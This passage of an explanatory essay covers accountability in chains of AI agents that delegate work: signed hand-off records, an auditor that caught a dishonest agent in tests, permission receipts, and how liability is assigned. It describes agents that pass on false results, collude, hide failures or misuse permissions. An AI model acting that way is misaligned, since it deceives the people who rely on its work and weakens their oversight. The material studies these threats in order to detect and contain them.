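To authenticate the file, the service that hosts each agent hashes every output and signs the hash. The language model never holds the key, so an outsider who manipulates the model can't make it sign something else. The paper compares three designs for recording who hired each agent. In two of them, only the hired agent's host signs the link to the agent above it, so anyone who steals Table Reader's key can claim that any firm hired it. In the third, both hosts sign a record of the hand-off, so the thief would also need Parser Builder's key.

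The third design worked in all 30 test tasks that combined A2A, MCP and a small language model on one computer. The tasks took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any evidence. A design with one signature took 826, so some of the 42-millisecond difference is probably noise. In a cloud test across three data centre zones, all 1,000 valid chains passed verification, which took about 5 milliseconds per chain.

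The main drawback is the coordination required, since each hand-off fails unless Parser Builder's host is online to sign it. Two hosts can still collude to invent a link between them. If Table Reader releases a bad module, its host will still sign it.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies chains in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to the next. Each message contains the deadline, the agents allowed to take part, the work done at that step, the work remaining, and a hash of the previous message. The sender signs it and forwards the whole history.

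After a failure, an auditor checks the signatures and hashes with ordinary code. A language model then searches the history for misconduct that leaves the signatures intact, such as passing on a false result. The researchers tested this on teams of four agents, one of them dishonest, using 13 kinds of attack on accuracy, cost or confidentiality. The agents blamed included the dishonest one 98 percent of the time.

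Precision was lower, at 83 percent, partly because some faults can be traced only to a pair of agents. If Parser Builder says that a message from Table Reader had an invalid signature, the auditor can't tell whether Table Reader sent it that way or Parser Builder is lying. Laws and colleagues suggest watching which agents appear repeatedly in such pairs.

The 98 percent figure would probably be lower in practice. The language model treated every case as an attack, so the test doesn't show how often the model would flag an honest agent after an ordinary mistake. The culprits also never worked together. The model did worst, at 83 percent, when an agent had corrupted an intermediate result, which is the case most like a faulty table module.

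Records can also help while the work is under way. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues built, each agent keeps its commitment to the agent above it while it manages its commitments to the agents below. Links between the records show which commitments support which. If Table Reader goes offline on Wednesday, Parser Builder can close that commitment and hire a replacement, but it still owes the delegator a parser by Friday.

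The links improved scores on a benchmark that divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish alone. With GPT-5.4, removing the links cut the average task score from 72.8 to 60.8. Removing the delegating agent's explicit duty to manage the work it had handed out cut the score to 60.4. In the full system, agents changed course after 99 percent of failures, but this solved the problem only 67 percent of the time. Because these agents shared a goal, none stood to gain by hiding a failure.

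### Permission to act is not proof of good work

Another kind of record shows what each agent was allowed to do. Suppose the delegator lets Parser Builder read 50 sample invoices, and Table Reader needs only ten. Parser Builder should be able to pass on access to those ten without handing over its own login. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation, because permissions get narrower at each step.

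*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes recording such permissions in signed receipts. It was an Internet-Draft that expired on 22 November 2026. Before an agent acts, the user signs a receipt that lists permitted and forbidden actions, a time window, and a hash of the agent's instructions. A public log records the receipt. An agent that passes on work issues a sub-receipt, which must keep every prohibition and stay within the original time window.

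Nelson also requires each sub-receipt to permit strictly less than the one above it. If Parser Builder had access to only ten invoices and Table Reader needed the same ten, the rule would block the hand-off. Parser Builder would then have a reason to request an eleventh invoice it doesn't need. Prakash's tokens avoid this because they allow equal permissions and forbid only wider ones.

Each of those tokens sets a spending limit, but the tokens don't track total spending. An agent with a 20-dollar limit could authorize three subcontractors to spend 20 dollars each unless the software running the agents keeps count.

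Each time an agent uses its access, *AgentCap* (2026) checks the whole chain for valid signatures and withdrawn permissions, so if the delegator withdraws Parser Builder's permission, Table Reader's stops working too. Under *Mandato* (2026), an agent can't remove a requirement for human confirmation when it delegates.

All this can show that Table Reader had permission to open the ten invoices, but not that it took the total from the right column. Laws and colleagues make the same point about limits on authority in general. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan give the example of an agent that has permission to book a flight but books the wrong airport. The permission itself may also not match what the user wanted. Nelson notes that someone who lets an agent write to a calendar may not have meant to let it delete every event.

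In the invoice example, the delegator should therefore ask for permission records if it needs to check who saw its data, and for a test report if it needs to check whether the parser works.

### Who pays when the subcontractor fails?

Tomašev and colleagues want liability to follow the contracts. If Table Reader's module causes a loss, the delegator claims from Parser Builder, which can't excuse itself by blaming Table Reader. Parser Builder then claims from Table Reader under their own agreement.

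*Delegation Rights* (2026) supports this by suggesting the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Parser Builder chose Table Reader, set its test and could inspect the module, while the delegator could do none of these. The same principle makes the delegator responsible for errors in its own answer key.

Parser Builder may still recover little. If the module met the rule of 196 tables out of 200, Table Reader has kept its promise, and Parser Builder has no claim for the 60 dollars it spent on a parser that failed. If the module fell short, a refund of 25 dollars still leaves a loss of 35. A 35-dollar bond from Table Reader would cover the rest, though that is a lot to ask of an agent earning 25.

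Losses can also be much larger than the price of the job. Suppose an error in the module later makes the delegator overpay its suppliers by 2,000 dollars. Even if Parser Builder has accepted full liability, that helps the delegator only if Parser Builder has 2,000 dollars or insurance.

In a long delegation chain, people may lose track of who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in the contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for renewed authority.

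Parser Builder could reasonably take the first option when it hires Table Reader, because the job is small and the delegator will test the result. An agent that asked about every 10-dollar subcontract would save its owner very little work. But if Table Reader proposes to send real invoices to an outside text-recognition service, Parser Builder should stop and ask, because nobody can reliably undo that.

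### When the delegatee wants to hide its suppliers

Parser Builder may not want the delegator to know about Table Reader, because the delegator could then hire Table Reader directly next time. Knowing good suppliers may be a large part of what Parser Builder sells. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent may have such reasons.

But secrecy can hurt the delegator in ways that a test of the parser won't reveal. If the delegator orders a second parser from another firm as a backup, both parsers may use Table Reader and fail on the same tables. The delegator also can't tell who has its invoices. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues that the owner of data should have a say in whether a business partner may give the data to a sub-agent, and in how much that sub-agent can reach. Its scheme enforces such limits on what the sub-agent can request from the system, but not on what the partner tells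 the sub-agent directly.

The signed records described above make secrecy difficult. The scheme by Laws and colleagues requires a list of permitted agents at the start and gives every agent the history so far. Liu and Yu's verifier rejects a chain with missing records, so Parser Builder can't leave Table Reader out. Parser Builder could instead show the full records only to an auditor that both sides trust, and the auditor would report whether it found a problem without naming Table Reader.

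The two sides could also add terms like these to their acceptance rule:

```json
"subcontracting": {
  "allowed": true,
  "furtherSubcontracting": false,
  "mayReceive": ["made-up sample tables"],
  "subcontractor": "(hash of its name and a long random number)",
  "liable": "parserbuilder.example"
}
```

The hash hides Table Reader's name but lets Parser Builder prove it later, so Parser Builder can't blame a different agent after a failure. The delegator still has to trust Parser Builder's claim that it hired no other agents.

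This is a fair compromise for the invoice parser because Table Reader can work from made-up tables, and the delegator can test the result without knowing who wrote which part. If Table Reader had to see real invoices, the delegator should insist on knowing its name before agreeing.
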